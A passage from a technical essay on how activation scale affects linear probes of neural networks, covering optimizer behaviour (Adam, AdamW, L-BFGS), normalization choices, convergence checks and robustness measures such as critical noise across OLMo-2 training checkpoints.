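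Adam therefore reduces the influence of scale without removing it. In the two-coordinate example, the larger weight at the minimum is 0.89 when c = 1. Adam moves each weight by about the learning rate per step, so with a learning rate of 0.001 the probe needs at least 890 steps to reach that value. At c = 0.1, the required weight is ten times as large, and so is the number of steps.

Real probes may need far larger weights. The best counting probe that Shaffy and colleagues fitted to Qwen3-4B had a weight norm of about 2,341. If that norm were spread evenly over 2,560 coordinates, each weight would have a magnitude of about 46, and Adam would need at least 46,000 steps to reach it at a learning rate of 0.001. Ten passes through 2,000 examples in batches of 100 take only 200 steps.

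Adam and gradient descent also give different probe directions when stopped early, even though both would reach the same probe if run to convergence. In the two-coordinate example, the first steps of gradient descent point along the mean difference, which gives 70.2% accuracy. Adam's first steps move both weights by the same amount, which gives 73.2%.

### Decoupled weight decay

AdamW is a version of Adam that shrinks the weights separately from the gradient step:

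w ← (1 − ηk)w − η m/(√q + ε).

Here k is the weight decay coefficient used to train the probe, not the one used to train the model. Weight decay is equivalent to an L2 penalty under plain gradient descent but not under AdamW, which divides the gradient term by √q and leaves the decay term undivided, so setting k to 0.01 in AdamW does not fit a ridge or logistic probe with λ = 0.01.

Xie and Li (2024) showed in *Implicit Bias of AdamW* that if AdamW converges while using all the examples at every step, the decay instead limits each weight to at most 1/k in absolute value, where k is the decay coefficient. The point it reaches satisfies the standard conditions for a minimum of the original loss under that limit. For a linear probe with squared or logistic loss, any such point does minimize the loss under the limit.

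A simplified version of Adam that uses only the sign of each gradient shows where the bound comes from. Xie and Li's proof also relies on Adam's resemblance to this method. Each step adds at most η to a weight's absolute value, while decay multiplies the old value by 1 − ηk. A weight already at 1/k can therefore reach at most (1 − ηk)/k + η = 1/k, so a probe that starts at zero never crosses the bound.

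The bound applies to weights on the activations as given, so scale matters again. When activations are multiplied by c, a bound of 1/k becomes a bound of c/k on the weights in the original units. With k = 1, the two-coordinate probe is unconstrained at c = 1 and reaches 86.8% accuracy. At c = 0.1, the bound holds the informative coordinate's weight to a ninth of its best value, and accuracy falls to 73.4% even after full convergence.

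With k = 0.01, each weight can reach 100, so the bound would rarely matter at convergence. Most fits are also too short for the theorem to apply, because it requires learning rates whose sum grows without limit and a probe's schedule usually ends after a fixed number of steps. Approaching the bound takes on the order of 1/(ηk) steps, or 250,000 with η = 0.0004 and k = 0.01. The theorem also does not cover training on small random batches, where noisy gradients keep √q away from zero and let the decay shrink weights that are well below the bound. In a short AdamW fit, early stopping probably restrains the probe more than weight decay does.

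The update rules give an exact way to compensate for a common factor c, as long as the fit starts at zero and the intercept keeps its own settings. (With Adam, ε also has to grow by c, but it is usually too small to matter.)

| Fitting method | Changes that keep the predictions the same |
|---|---|
| Closed-form ridge | λ times c² |
| Gradient descent with an L2 penalty | learning rate divided by c², λ times c² |
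| Adam without weight decay | learning rate divided by c |
| AdamW | learning rate divided by c, decay coefficient times c |

Someone who switches from ridge regression to AdamW and keeps using the c² rule will therefore overcorrect.

### Separable data, tolerances and intercepts

When coordinates outnumber training examples, a linear boundary can usually separate the examples perfectly, and unpenalized logistic regression then has no finite solution. Doubling the weights of any separating probe lowers its loss, so the weights grow for as long as the algorithm runs.

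Gradient descent converges slowly to the boundary with the largest distance to the nearest examples. Multiplying all coordinates by a common factor c does not change this boundary, but rescaling them individually does, because it changes the relative distances between examples. In the simplest case, each class has one example, and the two examples are centred on zero and differ by 1 in the first coordinate and 4 in the second. Gradient descent then gives the second coordinate four times the weight of the first. If the second coordinate shrinks tenfold, its relative weight in the original units falls a hundredfold. Under Adam, the two weights grow equally, so the same shrinkage lowers this relative weight only tenfold. Neither probe has a penalty, and more steps would not make them agree. The closed-form discriminant does not depend on how individual coordinates are scaled, but only if there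 are enough examples to invert the covariance.

A very small L2 penalty restores a unique minimum. It also makes the fit depend on the scale of the activations again, so λ has to change in proportion to c².

Standard solvers for logistic regression have stopping rules that depend on the scale of the activations. Scikit-learn's default solver, L-BFGS, stops when the largest component of the gradient falls below a tolerance, 0.0001 by default. With balanced classes, an averaged loss and zero weights, the gradient for each coordinate is a quarter of the difference between its class means. If all these differences are below 0.0004, the solver stops before updating the weights, and the probe is at chance. Larger activations have larger gradients, so the same tolerance requires a more precise fit. Among the models that Sadeghi and Becker studied, typical coordinates are some 600 to 800 times as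 large in Gemma-3-12B as in LLaMA-3.1-8B, so for similar data the same tolerance is that much looser for LLaMA. Scaling the tolerance by the same factor as the activations would keep the stopping point comparable.

Solvers that penalize the intercept can also misplace the decision threshold, even when a researcher follows the c² rule correctly. Suppose two equally common classes have means of 4 and 6 on one coordinate, each with a standard deviation of 1. The best threshold is 5, which gives 84% accuracy. With squared loss and the same λ on the weight and the intercept, the fitted threshold is 5/(1 + λ). At λ = 0.1, the threshold is about 4.5 and accuracy falls to 82%.

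If this coordinate grows tenfold and λ stays at 0.1, the threshold stays in the right place relative to the data. Multiplying λ by 100, as the rule requires, moves the threshold to 0.45 in the original units. The probe then assigns nearly every example to the upper class, and accuracy drops to 50%. Scikit-learn's "liblinear" solver penalizes the intercept in a similar way, but with a logistic loss. Centring the activations prevents this failure when the classes are balanced, and using a solver that does not penalize the intercept prevents it in general.

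### Batch normalization before image probes

Researchers who train image encoders ran into these problems years ago, because they often fit probes to more than a million images by gradient descent. Many place a batch normalization layer before the probe. This layer subtracts each coordinate's mean over a small batch of images and divides by its standard deviation, so it z-scores the features one batch at a time.

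In *StableRep*, Tian, Fan and colleagues (2023) trained an encoder on synthetic images and probed it on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes. They used no weight decay because earlier work had found that it hurt such probes. They trained the probe for 90 passes through the data and tried nine learning rates, the largest 500 times the smallest.

| Length of encoder training | With batch normalization | Without | Difference |
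|---|---|---|---|
| 35 epochs | 73.5% | 71.4% | +2.1 |
| 105 epochs | 75.2% | 75.4% | −0.2 |

Longer training seems to improve the encoder by 4.0 points without batch normalization, but by only 1.7 points with it. More than half of the apparent improvement therefore depends on how the researchers fitted the probe. The probe had no explicit penalty that could explain this. A common scale factor is also an unlikely cause, because a 500-fold range of learning rates can compensate for about a 22-fold change in scale. Unequal scales or correlations among the coordinates are more plausible causes. Tian and colleagues suggest that batch normalization helps when the encoder has not yet converged. The two encoders come from separate training runs with different schedules, so they only approximate two checkpoints of one run.

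Probes for the smaller datasets were instead fitted using L-BFGS, with an L2 penalty chosen from 45 candidates. On these datasets, the longer schedule raised average accuracy over 11 datasets from 83.7% to 84.7%. The tasks differ too much from ImageNet for a comparison to show which method measures the improvement more accurately.

Marks, Knott and colleagues (2024) made a broader comparison in *A Closer Look at Benchmarking Self-Supervised Pre-training with Image Classification* (this is a different Marks from the one who studied truth probes). They probed 26 pretrained image models, all with 100 passes and a base learning rate of 0.1. They also classified each image by its 20 nearest neighbours among the labelled activations. This method requires no fitting, and multiplying all the activations by the same factor doesn't change its results. The table shows accuracy for sorting photographs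 of living things into 1,103 biological families.

| Model | Neighbours, raw | Neighbours, z-scored | Linear probe, raw | Linear probe, batch-normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimSiam | 32.8% | 33.6% | 9.5% | 45.9% |
| MaskFeat | 10.0% | 17.9% | 8.2% | 31.4% |
| DINO (ResNet-50) | 40.1% | 40.5% | 50.1% | 51.3% |

A score of 9.5% greatly understates how much information SimSiam's raw activations contain about the families, because nearest neighbours score 32.8% on the same activations. Z-scoring barely changes the nearest-neighbour score, so the relative sizes of the coordinates seem to matter little. The 9.5% score is most likely low because the activations as a whole were too small for the learning rate. For MaskFeat, z-scoring nearly doubles the nearest-neighbour score, which suggests that the coordinates also differ in scale.

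The raw probe even ranks SimSiam below Jigsaw, an older method, at 9.5% against 11.9%, whereas with batch normalization SimSiam leads by 45.9% to 19.6%. This reversal is very unlikely to be due to chance, since three repeated fits of a probe for another model on the same dataset had a standard deviation of only 0.14 points.

Marks and colleagues found the same dependence on the number of steps when they trained whole models instead of probes. Batch normalization helped MaskFeat a lot in short training runs but only a little in long ones, as one would expect if unequal scales slow the fit.

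### A later test on EEG encoders

Those results are from 2023 and 2024, and neither comparison changed scale alone, because batch normalization also centres the activations. Later tests seem to be rare. *Large Reported CHB-MIT Adaptation Gains Disappear with Pretrained Encoders and Matched Probes* has the most informative one, which fitted several probes to the same BIOT encoder activations. The scores are ROC-AUC on one split with two test patients.

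| Probe | Pretrained encoder | Random encoder | Random encoder's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW, raw activations | 55.0 | 90.1 | 35.1 |
| AdamW, z-scored activations | 79.1 | 88.4 | 9.3 |
| Logistic regression | 84.0 | 89.1 | 5.1 |

Both AdamW probes used a learning rate of 0.0004 and ten passes through the data. Z-scoring cannot add linear information, so the pretrained encoder's 24-point improvement must come from how the probe was fitted. On the Siena recordings, tested on five different groups of held-out people, z-scoring raised the pretrained encoder's score from 51.3 to 68.6. It also cut the apparent benefit of training the encoder further from 9.2 points to 1.7, with the same encoders and optimizer.

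The raw probes had probably not finished learning. In 58 of 90 fits, the best validation score came in the last pass. Overall scale explains only part of this. On this dataset, the random encoder's activations were 3.5 to 3.7 times as large as the pretrained encoder's, which lets AdamW change the probe's scores that much faster. But the pretrained activations had a standard deviation of about 1.2, so z-scoring hardly changed their overall scale. Differences in scale between coordinates, or nonzero means, must have slowed the fit.

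The same study contains an accidental test of a linear change of coordinates. It re-examined earlier work by Dani and Liebe, whose released code fitted the probe for the CBraMod encoder after an extra linear layer left over from the encoder's training, which CBraMod's own code removes before probing. With dropout switched off in both cases, the probe scored 92.0 on the encoder's own output and 83.3 after the extra layer. That layer shrinks some directions by a factor of up to 8 million relative to the largest, and the directions it shrinks more than a hundredfold hold 67.5% of the variance in the encoder's output. In exact arithmetic, a linear probe could undo the layer with large enough weights, but ten passes of AdamW did not undo it, and rounding may have destroyed some of the smallest directions.

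### Checking that a probe has converged

The size of the gradient at the end of the fit is the easiest thing to check. Its raw size depends on activation scale, so it is better to divide each component by the standard deviation of its coordinate. For squared loss on centred activations without a penalty, the result is the covariance between the probe's remaining errors and the z-scored coordinate, which can be compared across checkpoints. The loss should be averaged over examples, as in the EEG study's convergence rule, because summing over n examples makes the gradient n times as large.

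A fit can still be far from finished when the gradient is small. Along a direction with variance v, the gradient is v(a − a*), so if v is small, the gradient can be small even when a is far from a*. In the first table of this section, the probe covers only 5% of the distance to a* at v = 0.01, yet the remaining gradient is less than a hundredth of a*.

A researcher can catch such cases by fitting the same objective to the same activations with a converged solver, either closed-form ridge regression or L-BFGS in 64-bit arithmetic at a much stricter tolerance, and comparing the two probes' predictions on held-out examples. Comparing accuracy alone can miss a problem, because two probes can make the same number of mistakes on different examples. Unpenalized logistic regression has no converged solution on separable data, so both fits need the same small penalty. If the researcher stopped early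 on purpose, the two fits will differ, and the researcher should report ηt at every checkpoint with the early-stopped curve.

The most direct way to check whether scale affects the results is to multiply the saved activations by ten, before any normalization, and rerun everything with the same settings. If the procedure doesn't depend on scale, the predictions will be the same apart from rounding. If accuracy at a checkpoint changes by three points, a three-point rise elsewhere in the curve could be due to scale. Dividing the activations by ten is also a useful test, because a fit that is already close to convergence may pass the first test but fail this one. Using factors of 16 and 1/16 instead removes almost all rounding differences. Activations saved in float16 should be converted to 32 bits first, because float16 cannot hold values above 65,504 and some models' activations come within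 a factor of three of that limit.

Multiplying all coordinates by one number cannot reveal whether a probe is sensitive to changes in the scale of individual coordinates, so the researcher can also multiply only a random half of them by ten. Z-scoring followed by a converged fit passes this test too, while global rescaling with a fixed penalty generally fails it.

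## Whether activation scale is part of what a probe should measure

All the methods described so far are meant to keep activation scale from affecting a probe's score. Whether that is right depends on what the researcher wants to claim.

One view is that scale is a nuisance, because later blocks of a pre-layer-norm model normalize each activation before using it. The opposing view is that probes should keep scale, for two reasons. Some inputs may produce longer vectors than others, and the difference may carry information. Scale also affects robustness, because noise of a fixed size does less harm when the activations of two classes are far apart.

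These arguments concern different quantities. Write an activation as

x = c · r · u

where c is the activation scale of the checkpoint and layer, r is the RMS of this particular vector relative to c, and u is a vector with an RMS of 1. The factor c is the same for every example, so it cannot help a probe tell examples apart. The relative length r can.

| Treatment | Common scale c | Relative length r | Relative sizes of coordinates |
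|---|---|---|---|
| Raw activations, tuned λ | offset by λ | kept | kept |
| Global rescaling | removed | kept | kept |
| Z-scoring | removed | kept | equalized |
| Layer normalization without gain | removed | removed | kept |
| Whitening | removed | kept | equalized, along with correlations |

Only layer normalization discards r, so a researcher can remove c without losing any information in r. A linear probe can use that information only to the extent that the activation vectors share a direction. If they pointed equally in all directions, long and short vectors would both average to zero, and no weighted sum of coordinates would separate them well. Real activations often share a direction because some of their coordinates are large and nearly constant, and longer vectors have a larger component along that direction.

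### How far later blocks ignore scale

A common scale hardly affects the model's output, but it does affect the gradients during training. When McClendon and colleagues removed single large coordinates of the sink token, without further training, the gradient reaching that token grew roughly in inverse proportion to the token's RMS. Scale can therefore influence what a model learns next, but this is no reason to include it in a measure of what a probe can read now.

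The length of a single vector can also affect the model's output. A pre-layer-norm block adds the same update to h as to 2h, so the update turns the longer vector less. If the update is half as long as h and at a right angle to it, it turns h by 27 degrees but 2h by only 14. A single token with an unusually long vector therefore keeps more of its earlier content. A change in c does not have this effect if all the updates grow by the same factor.

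The nuisance argument also needs adjusting for OLMo 2. According to the models' technical report, *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the attention and feed-forward steps both read the raw residual stream, and the model normalizes their outputs. In the attention step, a common factor still cancels because the model normalizes the queries and keys that determine the attention weights, and then normalizes the result. But the feed-forward step applies a smooth nonlinear function before normalizing, so doubling its input can change the direction of its output as well as the size.

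### Vector length as a signal

An activation vector's length seems to carry little information about a word's part of speech. In *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, Vardhan and Teja (2026) fitted part-of-speech probes on Pythia-410M. Accuracy was 82.3% with the full vector, 81.6% with only its direction and 29.7% with only its length (chance is 16.7%). Length also correlated with a word's depth in the grammatical tree (r = 0.142), but it accounts for only 2% of the variation.

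They also changed either the direction or the length of activations in eight middle layers, moving the vector equally far in both cases. For vectors of typical length 15–25, a displacement of 5 raised the model's prediction loss by 3.76 when it changed the direction and by 0.70 when it changed the length. But changing the length reduced accuracy more on pairs of sentences that differ in subject–verb agreement. The model's accuracy fell from 89.5% to 69.1% when they changed the length, and to 87.9% when they changed the direction.

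Vardhan and Teja conclude that length helps the model compute syntax, but their method might also explain the result. They chose at random whether to lengthen or shorten the vectors. If the two sentences of a pair received opposite changes, the comparison between them would be noisy regardless of what length encodes. The loss result also reversed in TinyLlama, which uses RMSNorm. There, changing the length did about five times as much damage as changing the direction at small displacements, so the role of length seems to depend on the architecture.

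Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *The Tell-Tale Norm*, propose the length of a model's activations as a signal of how intensively it is reasoning. They trained sparse autoencoders, networks that approximate each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, and looked for features that were more active when the model wrote out its reasoning than when it answered directly. Across the layers of four models, the rank correlation between activation length and the activity of these features was 0.84–0.88.

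Part of this correlation may come from scale itself. The autoencoders compute feature activity from raw activations, so the same feature tends to look more active in a layer where all activations are larger. Both quantities also rise sharply in the last quarter of the layers. In a comparison within one layer, which avoids this problem, Zhang and colleagues found that activation vectors in layer 34 of Qwen3-8B stayed longer when the model wrote out its reasoning.

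Their theoretical argument uses Pythagoras' theorem. Suppose reasoning adds a component at a right angle to everything else in the activation. If the rest has length 10 and the new component has length 3, the total length rises to √109, or about 10.4. Any other component of length 3 at a right angle would lengthen the vector by the same amount, so length alone cannot identify reasoning. The output of a linear probe along the new component would rise from 0 to 3, a much clearer signal than a 4% increase in length.

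Zhang and colleagues also shrank the longest activations in the last quarter of the layers to a tenth of their length. In Qwen3-14B, this hurt performance on reasoning tasks far more than shrinking the activations of the same share of randomly chosen tokens. The tokens with long activations therefore matter to the model, but the experiment does not show that length itself carries the information, because shrinking an activation also weakens the earlier layers' contributions relative to what later layers add.

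Zhang and colleagues then used vector length to guide the model, for example by repeating a layer's computation where vectors were unusually long, and reported an average relative improvement of 4.51% across benchmarks. One of their methods sums the vector lengths over all tokens in each candidate answer and picks the answer with the largest total, which favours answers with more tokens as well as longer vectors. They caution that vector length is not a complete measure of reasoning, since it varies with the subject and difficulty of a task.

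Even if an activation's length signals reasoning, the scale common to all activations need not be part of that signal. Zhang and colleagues call an activation unusually long when its length exceeds the upper quartile of lengths in the current response by 1.5 times the interquartile range. Multiplying all activations by c also multiplies this threshold by c, so the rule depends only on r and selects the same tokens.

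To test whether activation length helps predict a property, a researcher can fit one probe on layer-normalized activations and another on the same activations plus the logarithm of each vector's original length. If the second probe has higher held-out accuracy, normalization has removed useful information.

### Critical noise in OLMo-2 1B

The argument for keeping c is based on robustness. Reblitz-Richardson (2026) tests it directly in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, which probes 37 checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B, saved every 1,000 steps from initialization to step 36,000. The dataset has 240 sentence pairs in which changing one word turns a morally loaded sentence into a neutral one, such as "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman".

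For each of the 16 layers, Reblitz-Richardson averaged the activations over the tokens of a sentence and fitted a linear probe to tell the two kinds of sentence apart. The probes used Adam with a learning rate of 0.01 for 50 epochs, with no weight decay or early stopping. Reblitz-Richardson then added random Gaussian noise to the test activations, with the same standard deviation σ in every coordinate, and measured the same probe's accuracy again. The critical noise is the smallest σ among 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100 that brings accuracy below 60%.

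Critical noise depends on how far the examples lie from the probe's decision boundary. Let m be an example's distance from the boundary, positive if the probe classifies it correctly. The noise moves the activation towards or away from the boundary by a random amount with standard deviation σ, so the probe is right with probability Φ(m/σ). Accuracy under noise is the average of this probability over the test examples. If every example had the same m, accuracy would fall to 60% at σ = 3.9m. Multiplying the activations by c, with a probe that makes the same decisions, multiplies every m, and therefore the critical noise, by c.

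The table gives averages over layers, with critical noise in the raw units of the activations.

| Training step | Accuracy | Critical noise, all layers | Early layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 73.1% | 9.1 | 7.2 | 10.0 |
| 4,000 | 94.2% | 18.3 | 8.6 | 30.0 |
| 10,000 | 94.6% | 18.4 | 3.0 | 44.0 |
| 20,000 | 94.8% | 10.6 | 2.6 | 22.0 |
| 36,000 | 95.3% | 4.7 | 1.4 | 10.0 |

Accuracy stays near 95% from step 4,000 onward, while critical noise falls to about a quarter of its value. From these results alone, the property seems to become steadily more fragile after the model has learned it.

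Reblitz-Richardson then rescaled the activations of every layer and checkpoint to an RMS of 1, refitted the probes and repeated the test. Critical noise went from 13.8 at step 4,000 to 15.0 at step 36,000. This small rise may not be meaningful, because a single layer moving from 10 to 30 on the noise grid raises the average by 1.25. The pattern was the same on a second dataset, in which the moral meaning depends on combinations of milder words. Critical noise there fell from 6.6 to 1.8 in raw units and went from 4.1 to 5.9 after rescaling.

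Rescaling also removed most of the difference between layers. From step 10,000 on, the raw critical noise of late layers was 7 to 15 times that of early layers at the checkpoints in the table. After rescaling, the ratio stayed between 1.8 and 3.1 throughout training. Reblitz-Richardson does not treat the remaining factor of about 2 as real robustness, because layers with the same RMS can still spread their variance differently across directions.

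The two versions of critical noise imply that activation scale fell between steps 4,000 and 36,000. Dividing the raw value by the rescaled one gives a rough estimate of the RMS, which drops from 1.3 to 0.31, or about fourfold. For a probe with a fixed L2 penalty, the effective penalty would have been some 18 times as strong by the end. The RMS estimate is crude because it divides averages over layers with very different scales. It also describes activations averaged over tokens, which can shrink without any single vector getting shorter.

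As the previous section explains, 50 epochs of Adam at a fixed learning rate do not give equivalent probes at different activation scales. Rescaling the activations in the control is therefore not equivalent to scaling the noise by the RMS, although Reblitz-Richardson treats it that way. Some of the difference between the raw and rescaled curves may come from refitting the probes. Keeping the original probes and scaling only the noise would isolate the effect of units.

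### A fixed layer does not have a fixed scale

Reblitz-Richardson describes the scale problem as strictly one between layers, and recommends raw critical noise for comparing checkpoints at a fixed layer. The paper's own control contradicts this advice. Its averages cover the same 16 layers at every checkpoint, so the fall from 18.3 to 4.7 comes from changes within those layers. Rescaling removes the fall, so the scale of at least some of the layers must have changed. Elsewhere the paper attributes much of the change between checkpoints to scale. Comparisons across checkpoints therefore need rescaling as much as comparisons across layers do.

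The paper's fine-tuning experiment shows how a smaller difference in scale can affect a comparison. Reblitz-Richardson took the checkpoint at step 1,000 and fine-tuned it separately on fables and fairy tales, on repeated moral statements such as "Stealing is wrong", and on a non-moral text by Darwin. Peak probe accuracy was almost the same for all three models, at 74–75%. But the model trained on moral statements had the lowest critical noise, at 2.90 against 4.11 and 4.63 for the other two. (These values come from the distances m directly, which avoids the coarse grid.)

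That model's activations were also about 10% smaller. After rescaling, its critical noise was 1.37, compared with 1.75 and 1.87 for the others, so it remained the most fragile. Its estimated gap to the model trained on stories fell from 1.34 to 0.44, and the 95% interval for the smaller gap, 0.01 to 0.91, barely excludes zero. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that rescaling removed about two-thirds of the gap.

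This overstates the correction, because the two gaps are in different units. The rescaled values are multiples of the RMS, which is about 2.4 in these models, and dividing 1.34 by 2.4 gives 0.56 even if the models all have the same scale. In proportional terms, the model trained on moral statements was 29% and 37% below the others before rescaling, and 22% and 27% below afterwards. By that measure, scale explains roughly a quarter of the difference.

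The coarse grid of noise levels was a bigger problem here than in the main experiment. It had only five levels, the highest being 10, so most layers reached the maximum, and rescaling appeared to reverse the order of the models. The reversal disappeared when Reblitz-Richardson calculated critical noise from the distances. The study also covers only one model family. In five checkpoints of OLMo-3 7B, raw critical noise rose from 5.3 to 6.2 between steps 353,000 and 1.4 million, so the fall in the 1B model may not be typical.

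### Which disturbances have a fixed size

Raw critical noise is the right measure only if the disturbance stays the same size when the activations grow or shrink. Rounding error, which affects every model in use, grows and shrinks with them. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, measured how activations change when the same model processes the same text with a different number format or batch size (the number of texts it handles at once). In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, changing the batch size moved activations by about 1% of their length. This percentage was almost unrelated to the length itself, because floating-point numbers round in proportion to their size.

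Khatri found that this disturbance never changed probe accuracy on activations from the prompt by more than 0.47 percentage points across 1,392 comparisons, and that it changed only 0.076% of individual classifications. Noise at the rescaled critical level in OLMo-2 1B is about 14 times as long as the activation itself, more than a thousand times the relative size of the rounding error. This comparison is rough, because the models and tasks differ and rounding error is larger in directions where the activations vary more. Still, the gap is large enough to make it very unlikely that a fourfold fall in activation scale would make a probe like this one vulnerable to rounding error.

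Other limits are absolute, such as the largest value float16 can represent. When Khatri ran Gemma-3-4B in that format, all the recorded activations from the middle of the network onwards became unusable. Scale also matters when adding a steering vector of fixed length, because the vector changes a small activation proportionally more than a large one.

### Choosing a treatment to fit the claim

If the claim is that a property is present in the activations, their common scale, the relative sizes of their coordinates, and the correlations between coordinates are all irrelevant, because a linear probe can undo any invertible linear change. The researcher should fit each probe to convergence, choose the treatment that predicts the property best on validation data, and report accuracy on separate test data. Z-scoring with a tuned penalty is a good default, and whitening is worth trying when there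 are many more examples than coordinates. A probe trained only on layer-normalized activations could miss a property that the model encodes in the length of the activation vector. A low score is weak evidence that the information is absent, because the probe may have had too few labels.

A claim that the property has become easier to read needs a probe with limited resources, such as a few hundred labels and a fairly strong penalty. The probe's accuracy should depend on the relative sizes of directions, which determine which properties a penalized probe finds first, but not on the common scale, which anyone reading the activations can change by multiplying them by a constant. Global rescaling with a fixed dimensionless penalty κ meets both conditions. In the earlier two-coordinate example, the globally rescaled probe lost 17 points of accuracy when the informative coordinate shrank and the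 other grew. This loss, which z-scoring would hide, is a correct result in a study of how easily a weak probe can read the information, though it would be an error in a study of whether the information is present. If the claim is about what the next block of a pre-layer-norm model can read easily, layer normalization before the probe is a closer match than global rescaling.

A claim about robustness has to specify the disturbance. If the noise has a fixed absolute size, the researcher should leave the activations raw, because a change in c is then part of the answer. For rounding and other proportional disturbances, the noise should be a fixed fraction of the RMS. The shape of the noise also matters, because noise that is equal in all directions mostly tests distance from the boundary in the original coordinates, while noise shaped like the data's covariance tests that distance relative to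 how much the activations normally vary. In either case, calculating accuracy from the distances m is more precise than searching a coarse grid. Plotting each checkpoint's RMS beside the result shows how much of a change in raw critical noise comes from scale.
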